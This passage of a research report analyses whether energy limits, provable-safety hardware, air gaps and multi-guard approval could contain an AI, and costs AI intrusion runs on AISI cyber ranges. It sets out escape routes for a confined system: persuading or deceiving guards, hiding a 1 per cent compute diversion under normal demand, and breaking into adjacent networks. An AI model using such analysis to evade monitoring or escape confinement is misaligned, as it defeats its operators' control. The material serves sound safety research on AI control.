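In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro call for a stronger guarantee than RAND offers. They argue that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should run AI only where they have a mathematical proof that it meets their safety requirements. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

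Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal begins with *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a stated specification. An AI may write both the program and the proof, because people can check them without trusting the author. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be extremely hard. Their example is a 300-line program that checks a large mathematical library. They expect AI to speed up the search by splitting proofs into parts. If a proof is a string of 100 binary symbols, there are about 10³⁰ candidates. Splitting it into two separate proofs of 50 symbols each reduces the total to about 2 × 10¹⁵.

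The second part is *provably compliant hardware*, such as a chip that refuses to run any program without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this refusal to a law of physics, which a program could no more get around than an engineer could build a perpetual motion machine. The chip would delete its secret keys if sensors detected physical tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware, so the wider system must survive the loss.

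The chip runs only programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including many harmless ones. It therefore doesn't need a general procedure for deciding whether any given program will ever take some forbidden action. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no such procedure exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is necessary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property holds in all of them, a proof exists, even if it consists of checking every state in turn. If no proof exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

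The logic is right but less useful in practice than it looks. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a system may be safe even though nobody could ever prove it by checking every state. A violation may also exist that nobody can find. For example, a lock with a 256-bit key does not strictly keep out everyone without authorisation, because someone could open it by guessing the key, though in practice nobody will.

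The rack in the data centre poses a further difficulty because it runs a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of such models are too messy to verify easily. They expect that people will eventually deploy conventional programs instead, using other AI tools to extract the useful algorithms from neural networks. Until someone does this for a whole language model, the proofs can cover the hardware and software around the model but not the model itself.

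Formal reasoning can also produce unwelcome results. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a system cannot be safe, trusted and as capable as humans all at once. This result depends on strict definitions of all three properties, and the paper allows that looser ones may still be useful.

### Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

A proof concerns a mathematical description of a machine, and the machine may differ from the description. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) makes this its main objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's programme. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard.

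Dickson's best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of part of its landing computer for every permitted input. The check covered design faults, but not a broken transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50 to 40 per cent.

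The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that even with a proof of this kind, someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate enough. The speaker would rather spend that effort on listing the threats and examining them directly. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

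Goertzel's worry seems the less pressing of the two. New theories have usually left well-tested predictions intact, and engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics. A designer is more likely to overlook something physicists already understand. Sinkclose, a flaw disclosed in 2024, affects AMD processors going back to 2006 and required no new physics.

In reply to the modelling objection, Omohundro has argued that one can prove things about a physical system without simulating it in detail. He gives the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. Without friction, the sum of its energy of motion, ½mv², and the energy stored in the spring, ½kx², stays constant at some value E, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With a spring of stiffness 100 newtons per metre and half a joule of energy, that distance is 10 centimetres, however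 long the weight swings.

This is a good answer to the claim that every guarantee needs a complete simulation, because conservation laws can give firm bounds from very little information. But the 10-centimetre limit holds only if nobody pushes the weight, and a security proof has to allow for an adversary who will push wherever the model assumed nobody could. Tegmark and Omohundro list the general problem among their open challenges. Engineers would have to bound the error in treating a physical device as a computation, then work out what that error allows the device to do.

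Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* combines parts of both positions. It argues that specifying correct behaviour in software and rules is limited in principle, partly because any specification of a concept like "harm" must be incomplete. To get around this, Young is developing safety bounds that people can verify and that hardware enforces physically. For example, an electrician can check that a data centre circuit delivers at most 100 kilowatts without needing a complete definition of harm.

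### Safeguards that people have already defeated

Several of the safeguards in RAND's example have a poor record against human attackers. Keeping keys offline is a form of *air gap*, which means leaving a sensitive machine unconnected to outside networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached machines behind such a gap in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. A Faraday cage blocks radio waves but doesn't stop an employee from carrying a storage device out of the room. Ciphers fail when someone gives away the key. If people of normal intelligence have got past these measures, a superintelligence probably would too.

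Careless use can also make a sound mechanism ineffective. According to Tegmark and Omohundro, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000" for fifteen years. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but this one would be among the first anyone tried.

These cases don't show how often the safeguards fail, because failures become famous while intrusions that an air gap prevents leave little to report. Still, a more capable attacker could do at least what human attackers have done, so nobody should rely on any of these measures alone.

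Vermeer and Heitzenrater reasonably answer that the measures work together and that persuasion is uncertain. They treat people as *side channels*, which are ways to get around a security protocol without breaking it. An AI that tries to persuade a guard may fail, and the guard may report it. Operators can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret among them.

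Secret-splitting is mathematically as secure as the one-time pad. In a simple version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each guard gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two guards can draw the line and find the secret, but one guard alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Practical schemes use a finite set of numbers so that every possible secret stays equally likely. Using a parabola instead of a line raises the number of guards required to three.

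Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one guard and must persuade all three. If the guards decide independently, it succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. If half of the guards who refuse also report the attempt, there is an 83 per cent chance of at least one report. Operators may prefer to have five guards and require approval from any three, in case someone is ill. That raises the AI's chance to about 0.9 per cent.

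Adding guards helps only against persuasion that works on each guard independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a single deception, such as a convincing false emergency, would persuade every guard at once. The chance that all of them are persuaded is then about 5.1 per cent with three guards and still 5 per cent with ten.

Physics gives some support to the claim that persuasion is never certain. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every second, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten seconds. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that some of the future therefore remains unpredictable even with arbitrarily high intelligence, and the investigation it introduces also looks at chaos in the human brain. But a persuader doesn't need to forecast a guard's exact words. Con artists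 can't predict exactly what a victim will say either, and they often succeed by adjusting to the replies.

### Whether the whole is as strong as its strongest part

RAND and its critics disagree mostly about how the parts of a defence combine. If an attacker must get past every barrier, the chances of failure multiply, so three barriers that each fail 10 per cent of the time all fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who can choose among several routes needs only one to be open. Suppose a cipher fails one time in a million, the maintenance staff 2 per cent of the time, the software updates 1 per cent and the people who read the system's answers 3 per cent. An attacker who tries all four gets through 5.9 per cent of the time, and would do no noticeably worse against a perfect cipher.

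Vermeer and Heitzenrater mostly describe barriers one at a time, while their critics mostly look for ways around them. Tegmark and Omohundro side with the critics on this point. They quote the remark that security "is only as good as its weakest link", and conclude that hardware must be provably secure as well as software. They also expect AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want hardware, rather than small groups of officials, to control dangerous actions. But officials have to write the specifications and approve changes to them. Even if a computer is proven to admit nobody without valid credentials, an intruder can get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

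A very strong safeguard can protect the whole system only if every route to harm passes through it. Encryption can't do this for a confined language model, because someone has to read the answers. A cap on the power supply comes closer, because the rack can't compute without power, so the cap constrains every plan that needs computation inside the rack. But it has no effect on a plan that needs only one short message to the right person, or on work the system does on other computers once it has reached them.

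## The view that energy and computing costs hold an AI back much earlier

A cap on a rack's power is effective only because real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Some writers argue that practical energy and computing requirements hold an AI back long before the ultimate bounds do. Their arguments concern how efficient a thinking machine can be, how fast it can grow, and how much of the world it has the resources to simulate.

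### Why reliable bits and wires cost more

Cannell's dispute with Yudkowsky rests on an earlier essay, *Brain Efficiency* (Cannell, 2022), about the energy needs of conventional computers, which constantly erase bits and send signals along ordinary wires. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical minimum. If so, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match the brain, and a human-level machine could not then become a million times more efficient.

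A switch keeps its state because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1. Random heat can knock the switch over the barrier, and the chance that one kick supplies an energy E is about e^(−E/kT). Landauer's limit at room temperature is 0.018 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), and a barrier that low fails half the time. A barrier of 0.1 eV still fails about 2 per cent of the time.

A chip with ten billion transistors running at a billion cycles per second can switch 10¹⁹ times per second. To average one error about every twelve days, it needs an error rate of 10⁻²⁵ per switch. By the formula above, that requires a barrier of 1.5 eV, 83 times Landauer's limit. Cannell uses 1 eV, or 56 times the limit. A conventional chip turns all of this energy into heat each time it erases a bit.

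Sending bits along wires also takes energy. Cannell models a wire as a row of one-nanometre segments, each using 1 eV to pass a bit along. This gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per bit per millimetre, which he finds roughly agrees with measurements on real chips. The agreement may be partly luck, because a signal in a metal wire travels as an electromagnetic wave rather than from one electron to the next.

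Cannell then applies these figures to the brain. Its wiring, about a million kilometres carrying ten bits per second, would need about 1 watt. He treats each synapse, the junction between two neurons, as an analogue multiplier. Multiplying with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 eV each, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules in total. This adds 0.16 watts at 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, or 1.6 watts at 10¹⁵. Cannell puts the brain's actual power use at 10 watts, half the usual figure, so by his account it uses only about three to ten times the minimum.

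Ordinary chips are much less energy-efficient at running a network of the brain's size because they store its connection strengths in separate memory. Cannell assumes that these take up 10¹⁵ bits and are stored three centimetres from the processor. Reading them all once takes about 3,000 joules, so reading them a hundred times per second takes 300 kilowatts, three times the supply of the rack in the data centre. The brain keeps each connection strength at the synapse that uses it and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances. Chips can use less energy per copy of a network by running many copies together, so that each reading of the memory serves all of them.

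### Thermodynamic limits and engineering limits

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong post by DaemonicSigil, replied that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy use. A machine needs a high energy barrier to hold a bit securely, but in principle it can recover most of the barrier's energy and release only kT ln 2. Physics does not require analogue multiplication either. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 eV, compared with thousands of electronvolts for Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

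DaemonicSigil is right about the principle of how reliability affects erasure. The minimum heat is at most kT ln 2, which it reaches when erasure always succeeds. Cannell claimed in the discussion that kT ln 2 applies only to erasure that is infinitely slow or fails half the time. He was right that faster erasure takes more energy, but the minimum is zero when erasure fails half the time.

In the discussion of *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Cannell objected that such figures are averages over many trials, while a logic circuit must erase one particular bit reliably. But a chip's power consumption depends on the average, and a machine can spread the extra energy needed for reliability over many bits. If it erases 100 bits together and uses 50 kT more than the 100 kT ln 2 that Landauer's limit requires, the chance of any error is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², and the extra energy is only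 half a kT per bit.

Cannell's intuition holds for some ways of controlling a memory. In *Refining Landauer's Stack*, Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues (2020) study control signals that look the same forwards and backwards, such as a voltage that rises, holds steady and falls the same way it rose. With such signals, reliable erasure takes far more energy than Landauer's limit, and the energy needed grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. To avoid this, they propose developing signals that lack this symmetry.

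Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and he agreed that he should say so more consistently. This qualification is easily overlooked, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about a contest to check his claims, still describes them as concerning a "fundamental physical frontier".

His follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), states the claim more carefully. A design is on the practical frontier if nobody can improve one of its properties without making another worse. Cannell thinks the brain is close to this frontier, and that a reversible computer would use less energy but be larger, slower or more sensitive to noise. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A machine a million times more efficient would use about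 0.6 eV per operation, which Cannell considers too little for reliable irreversible hardware.

DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV would fit within that allowance. Yudkowsky's claim of a half-million-fold gap is therefore compatible with thermodynamics, but closing the gap would require hardware that recovers nearly all its energy and moves data using almost none, which nobody has built at scale. Cannell's figures are a reasonable guide to the next generations of ordinary chips, but a much weaker forecast of what a superintelligence could eventually design.

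### How much computing 20 watts allows

Both sides have to assume how much computation the brain does, and its energy use gives only an upper limit. The brain's 20 watts allow at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at body temperature (310 kelvin).

In the aleph.se post that gave a higher maximum, Anders Sandberg divides the erasures among 100 billion neurons with 8,000 synapses each. With the correct limit, each synapse gets about 8 million erasures per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed description of the electrical currents in a neuron, takes 1.2 million FLOP per simulated second. Running it for every synapse on 20 watts would leave only seven erasures per FLOP, fewer than the ten that Forethought assumed for an ideal chip. An irreversible computer at body temperature therefore couldn't simulate a brain in this much detail on the brain's own power supply. But Sandberg mentions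 a simpler neuron model that needs only 13 FLOP for every 1,200 that Hodgkin–Huxley needs, and nobody knows how much of the detail matters for thinking.

The same post also includes a far lower estimate of the brain's computation, in which each neural spike counts as one irreversible yes-or-no decision and the brain produces 10¹¹ spikes per second. At Landauer's limit this would take 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts, so by this estimate the brain uses almost 70 billion times the minimum. This figure differs from Cannell's factor of ten mostly because the two estimates count different things as an operation.

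Several physicists doubt that the brain is near Landauer's limit. The foundation Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts for its report on the brain's computing power, which used the brain's energy budget as one of four ways to estimate it. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel calls it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near the limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its output. Jared Kaplan, in another of the foundation's interviews, compares the energy method to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election, but he still finds the bound useful against people who say that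 nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

### Power as a brake on growth

Noosphere89's claim that Landauer's limit acts as a firebreak against an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is. A computer's power draw is its operations per second times the energy per operation. As long as engineers can reduce the energy per operation, computation can grow without more power. Once they reach the limit, ten times as much computation takes ten times as much power.

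Limits on energy and chip efficiency would eventually stop exponential growth. Suppose an AI starts with a 950-megawatt data centre and chips three million times less efficient than Forethought's ceiling. According to a comment in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, the world produces under 5 terawatts of power, about 5,000 times what the data centre draws. With all of that power and chips at the ceiling, the AI's computation could grow by a factor of about 16 billion, so these limits would take effect too late to offer much protection.

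Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the supply of chips would slow growth much sooner. New chips take months or years to arrive, and to become more capable, an AI has to train a successor on existing chips. He estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips in 2023, which could together perform about 10²⁶ FLOP per day, and that training a human-level system would take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

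If each further level of ability takes ten times as much training compute as the last and the first human-level system took 10²⁶ FLOP, the next needs 10²⁷, or about ten days on all of those chips. If the first took only 10²⁴, the next two levels take about a day in total and the third takes another ten days. By Cannell's own numbers, an AI could gain only two levels in a week in this case, though he says it might gain three. He also thinks an AI could not take over most of the world's chips, and that training across scattered data centres might be 10 to 100 times less efficient. The stock of chips has grown since 2023, and he expected such growth to change the estimate.

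Better software could get around the calculation by using fewer operations, because Landauer's limit does not determine how many a task needs. Cannell doubts that much improvement remains. He argues that programmers have already got everything they can out of the old Atari game consoles, and that even the best code could not make one run a modern game engine. He thinks evolution and AI researchers both arrived at neural networks because nothing much better exists. The comparison is weaker than it looks, since programmers knew exactly what an Atari had to do, while nobody yet knows the minimum computation that a given piece of reasoning requires. In the discussion with DaemonicSigil, Cannell called his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

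### Plans that cost too much to simulate

Another argument comes from computational physics, where researchers often know the equations that govern a material but lack the computing power to solve them. For example, they want to predict a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. An exact calculation has to cover every possible arrangement of the electrons. If each electron can be at ten positions along each of three dimensions, N electrons have 10³ᴺ possible arrangements. A small unit of a salt crystal has 28 electrons and therefore 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer could store the answer.

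Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones take more computing time. Suppose a supercomputer takes one minute to treat 100 electrons with a rough method called LDA, whose running time grows as the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, whose running time grows as the fourth power, takes 100 minutes. For 1,000 electrons, LDA takes about 17 hours and GW about two years. For 10,000 electrons, LDA takes two years and GW 19,000 years. Even GW can miss by several per cent, and its prediction for diamond is about 8 per cent off.

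An AI trying to design a new machine or disease entirely by calculation would face the same problem. Where it couldn't calculate accurately enough, it would have to experiment, and experiments take time, sometimes fail and may attract attention. This is a serious obstacle for a confined system, which has no laboratory.

Critics of this argument point to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The underlying physics of proteins also takes far too much computation to simulate exactly, yet a neural network trained on known structures beat earlier methods by a wide margin. This success shows that the computation needed for an exact solution is a poor guide to the computation needed for a useful one, though it doesn't show that band gaps or the behaviour of a new machine will be equally predictable.

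The argument also applies to modelling people. An AI with a month of chat logs might try to work out an employee's password by modelling the employee's mind. If the password is the name of a childhood cat that the employee never mentioned, the logs contain almost no information about it, and more computing won't supply it. But an attacker may be able to get the password another way, or may not need it at all.

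Operators judge a system by how well and how quickly it does its job, and any computation it uses on a hidden plan is unavailable for that job. A system that diverts half its computation takes twice as long to do its assigned work, and its operators may replace it or investigate why it is slow.

Smaller diversions are harder to notice. Suppose the rack runs at a tenth of its peak and, at the earlier figure of 10¹² FLOP per token, produces 100,000 tokens per second. If the system diverts 1 per cent of this, its ordinary work slows by about 1 per cent, which normal changes in demand could easily hide. In a month, the diverted computing produces 2.6 billion tokens, or about 2 billion words. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words in 64 years, so 2 billion words corresponds to more than twelve years of that intake.

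Operators therefore can't rely on slowness to reveal a hidden plan. They have a better chance if they record everything the model writes and have a person or another program read it, because a language model does most of its extended reasoning in text.

### What a system that is already running can do

In the first reply to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the commenter accepts Cannell's view of efficiency for the sake of argument and asks why it matters, since an AI could use a brain the size of a factory. A data centre that draws 950 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, uses as much power as 47.5 million human brains. The number of human-level systems it could run depends on how much power each one needs.

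| Power per human-level system | On the 100-kilowatt rack | In a 950-megawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts, as in a brain | 5,000 | 47.5 million |
| 1 kilowatt, Cannell's upper figure for a brain-sized model on many shared chips | 100 | 950,000 |
| 20 kilowatts, from the discussion of the prize | 5 | 47,500 |

Some past estimates of the energy an AI would need have been far too high. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, quoted on aleph.se, claimed that a computer with the mind's abilities would need more than 10 terawatts, and that reaching the brain's efficiency would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculates that the power figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, more than most estimates for the brain. Even at that rate, chips that deliver 10¹³ FLOP per joule would need only 40 megawatts.

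In the discussion of his post, Cannell agreed that energy would not be an especially tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expects it to be one for a superintelligence. He argues against a sudden explosion of intelligence followed by an attack with microscopic machines, but he does not conclude that AI is safe. He expects power-seeking systems to choose "much more covert strategies".

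Cannell's argument about retraining applies strongly to a confined system. To train a successor with 10²⁷ FLOP, the rack would have to run at its peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for 32 years. But the system doesn't need a successor to use the abilities it already has. Its developers have already trained it, and the same rack produces 100,000 tokens per second when running at a tenth of its peak.

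## What intrusion and persuasion cost in computation, energy and time

A language model acts by producing tokens, whether it is planning an intrusion, typing commands or writing to an engineer. The computation, energy and time an escape action takes therefore depend on how many tokens each attempt uses and how many attempts fail before one succeeds. Researchers have measured both for attacks on simulated computer networks. For persuasion, they have measured how long conversations last and how much people change their minds.

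### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds imitation company networks called *cyber ranges* and directs models to attack them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words. The model averaged 22 steps, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

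AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, on the same range, a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a model whose true rate is anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly succeed 3 times in 10. The results do show that a budget of 100 million tokens is sometimes enough.

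The Last Ones is an easy target because nobody defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has that access. However, an escape might need fewer than 32 steps, for instance if the second machine the system reached had an outside connection.

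AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has much stronger security. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route planted for models to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

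Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the time and cost of attacks on the range by two AI models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

These runs are better evidence about well-protected networks, but the models had unusual advantages. AISI switched off their safeguards, which would normally make them refuse such work. Automatic security software ran on the network, but no person or AI watched for intruders and responded. AISI also had to leave out some of the protection built into Windows, and the network had no real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra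 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes the models as in effect starting with the network already partly compromised.

That head start matters less for a confined system than for an outside attacker, because the rack already sits inside its operators' building and may share a network with other machines. If the operators have connected it to nothing, success on Zero Energy is weak evidence that it could get out. AISI ran every test with the internet off, but the models had an internal network to work on, and their task was to take control of it, not to leave it.

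Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, draws a similarly limited conclusion from the test. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He does not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team.

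The rack's operators can't assume that their model lacks these abilities, even if nobody trained it to break into computers. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees skill at cyberattacks as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working without supervision.

### Cheap attempts and repeated attempts

Smaller tasks cost less. In AISI's narrower tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, so the price of a run is a rough guide to the cost of finding a flaw. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the study, paid under $1 per run for its easier challenges, up to $20 for most of the rest and nearly $100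 for a few hard ones. The organisers knew these challenges had solutions. Software that thousands of people have already examined may have no useful flaw, and finding one could cost far more.

The price per run also doesn't account for failed attempts. Irregular therefore proposes measuring the *cost per success*, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, so its cost per success was about the cost of one run. If a model cost $168 per attempt and succeeded 3 times in 10, its cost per success would be $560.

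A larger token budget per attempt raises the success rate, but with diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. At this rate, reaching 60 per cent would take another 5.6 doublings, to 2.4 billion tokens per attempt.

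Separate attempts would take much less computation. Three independent attempts of 50 million tokens, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would use 150 million tokens in total and give a 66 per cent chance that at least one works. If a model fails for the same reason every time, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done on Zero Energy, repeating the attempt does not help. Each failure also gives the operators another chance to notice, which is a much bigger problem for the system than the tokens it uses.

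In AISI's example, the tokens needed grow exponentially with the success rate. If that pattern continued to 100 per cent, which is doubtful, the model would need 13 doublings beyond 50 million tokens, or about 400 billion tokens. The minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for that many tokens is still very low.

### The energy of one intrusion

To calculate this floor, take one run that uses the full budget of 100 million tokens. A language model stores what it learned in training as numbers called *parameters*. The *active* parameters are those it uses for a given token, and each requires about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Suppose the model has 10¹¹ active parameters. The run then takes

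10¹¹ parameters × 2 FLOP × 10⁸ tokens = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

With Forethought's estimate of 10 bit erasures per FLOP, this means 2 × 10²⁰ erasures. At Landauer's limit, each releases 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so the thermodynamic floor is

2 × 10²⁰ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ = 0.58 joules.

The energy floor for one run is about 0.57 joules, enough to lift an apple by about 60 centimetres. If only 3 runs in 10 succeed, the floor per success rises to 1.9 joules. A one-kilowatt supply delivers 86 million joules in a day, enough for about 150 million runs at the floor. Even the 400 billion tokens from the extreme example above would need only about 2,300 joules.

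Landauer's limit would constrain a 15-hour run on a perfect irreversible computer only if the operators capped its power at about 10 microwatts. The rack draws ten billion times as much. Bremermann's bound is even looser. If each FLOP handles 10 bits, a kilogram of matter computing at that bound could finish the run in about 10⁻³⁰ seconds.

### What real chips use

At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the peak efficiency this report assumes for AI chips, the same run takes 2 million joules, or 0.56 kilowatt-hours, which a two-kilowatt kettle uses in 17 minutes. That is close to the 0.4 kilowatt-hours that a human brain, running on 20 watts, would use in the 20 hours AISI allows a person for the same work.

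Chips seldom run at their peak, so 0.56 kilowatt-hours is too low. At a tenth of peak efficiency, the run would take 5.6 kilowatt-hours. It could take more, because the calculation assumes the number of active parameters and leaves out both cooling and the extra work of comparing each new token with a long stretch of earlier text. But a model can often save computation by storing and reusing its results for text it has already processed.

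The price of the Zero Energy runs gives a rough upper limit that doesn't depend on any of these assumptions. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would buy 1,680 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Over 15.4 hours, that averages 109 kilowatts, slightly more than the rack's 100. The actual figure must be far lower, because the price also covers chips, buildings and staff, unless OpenAI sells tokens at an enormous loss.

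A more realistic estimate starts from the price of renting chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling. Then $168 would buy 84 chip-hours, which would use 84 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 5.5 kilowatts over the run. That is about 4 joules per token, compared with the 0.02 joules calculated earlier for peak efficiency. The difference may come partly from poor use of the chips and partly from a model with more than 10¹¹ active parameters. Neither estimate replaces measuring the electricity used, but together they suggest that an intrusion of this size takes between a few kilowatt-hours and about a hundred.

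The rack could power 18 such runs at once, at 5.5 kilowatts each. If the system diverted 1 per cent of the rack's power, which its operators could easily miss, it would draw 84 kilowatt-hours in three and a half days.

More power would not necessarily make one run faster. An attacker has to try something, wait for the result and decide what to do next, and the computers it is attacking take time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and processed an average of 1,300 tokens per second. A model writes tokens one after another but can read many at once, so it probably read most of these tokens rather than writing them. The length of the run therefore depended on the number of successive steps and how long each one took. Signal delay between machines in the same building was negligible.

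### Training, and errors of a factor of a thousand

Training takes far more computation than any one run. Suppose a model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At 10 bit erasures per FLOP, the thermodynamic minimum is 15 million joules, or about 4 kilowatt-hours, enough to drive an electric car roughly 25 kilometres. Chips running at 10¹³ FLOP per joule would use 14 million kilowatt-hours. A 950-megawatt data centre could supply that in about 15 hours.

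A confined system is already trained, but even if we counted all of its training as part of a single intrusion, the rack would take less than two and a half minutes to draw the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires for the computation.

Several inputs to the calculation are guesses, so the table shows how much energy the 100-million-token run would use if each input were 1,000 times worse.

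| Change to the inputs | Thermodynamic floor | Real chips at peak efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 joules | 0.56 kilowatt-hours |
| 1,000 times more active parameters | 580 joules | 560 kilowatt-hours |
| 1,000 times more tokens | 580 joules | 560 kilowatt-hours |
| 1,000 times more erasures per FLOP | 580 joules | 0.56 kilowatt-hours |
| Chips 1,000 times less efficient | 0.58 joules | 560 kilowatt-hours |
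| All four together | 160 kilowatt-hours | 560 million kilowatt-hours |

No single error raises the floor above 580 joules, which the rack draws in 6 milliseconds. All four errors together raise it to 160 kilowatt-hours, which the rack draws in a little over an hour and a half, but the chips would need more than 600 years on the same supply. In that case the chips' energy use would stop the system, and Landauer's limit still would not bind.

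The price of the Zero Energy runs rules out anything so extreme for current models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used at most 1,680 kilowatt-hours, the thermodynamic minimum for that run can't have been higher, regardless of the model's size or how many bits its chips erased.

A large error in the computation estimate would matter just as little for training. If training took 1,000 times more computation than assumed, it would need at least 4,000 kilowatt-hours, which the rack's supply delivers in 40 hours. The uncertainty matters much more to operators choosing a power cap. At 100 watts, a run that needs 0.56 kilowatt-hours would take at least 5.6 hours, one that needs 84 kilowatt-hours would take at least 35 days, and one that needs 560 would take at least 233 days.

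### Persuasion against practised humans

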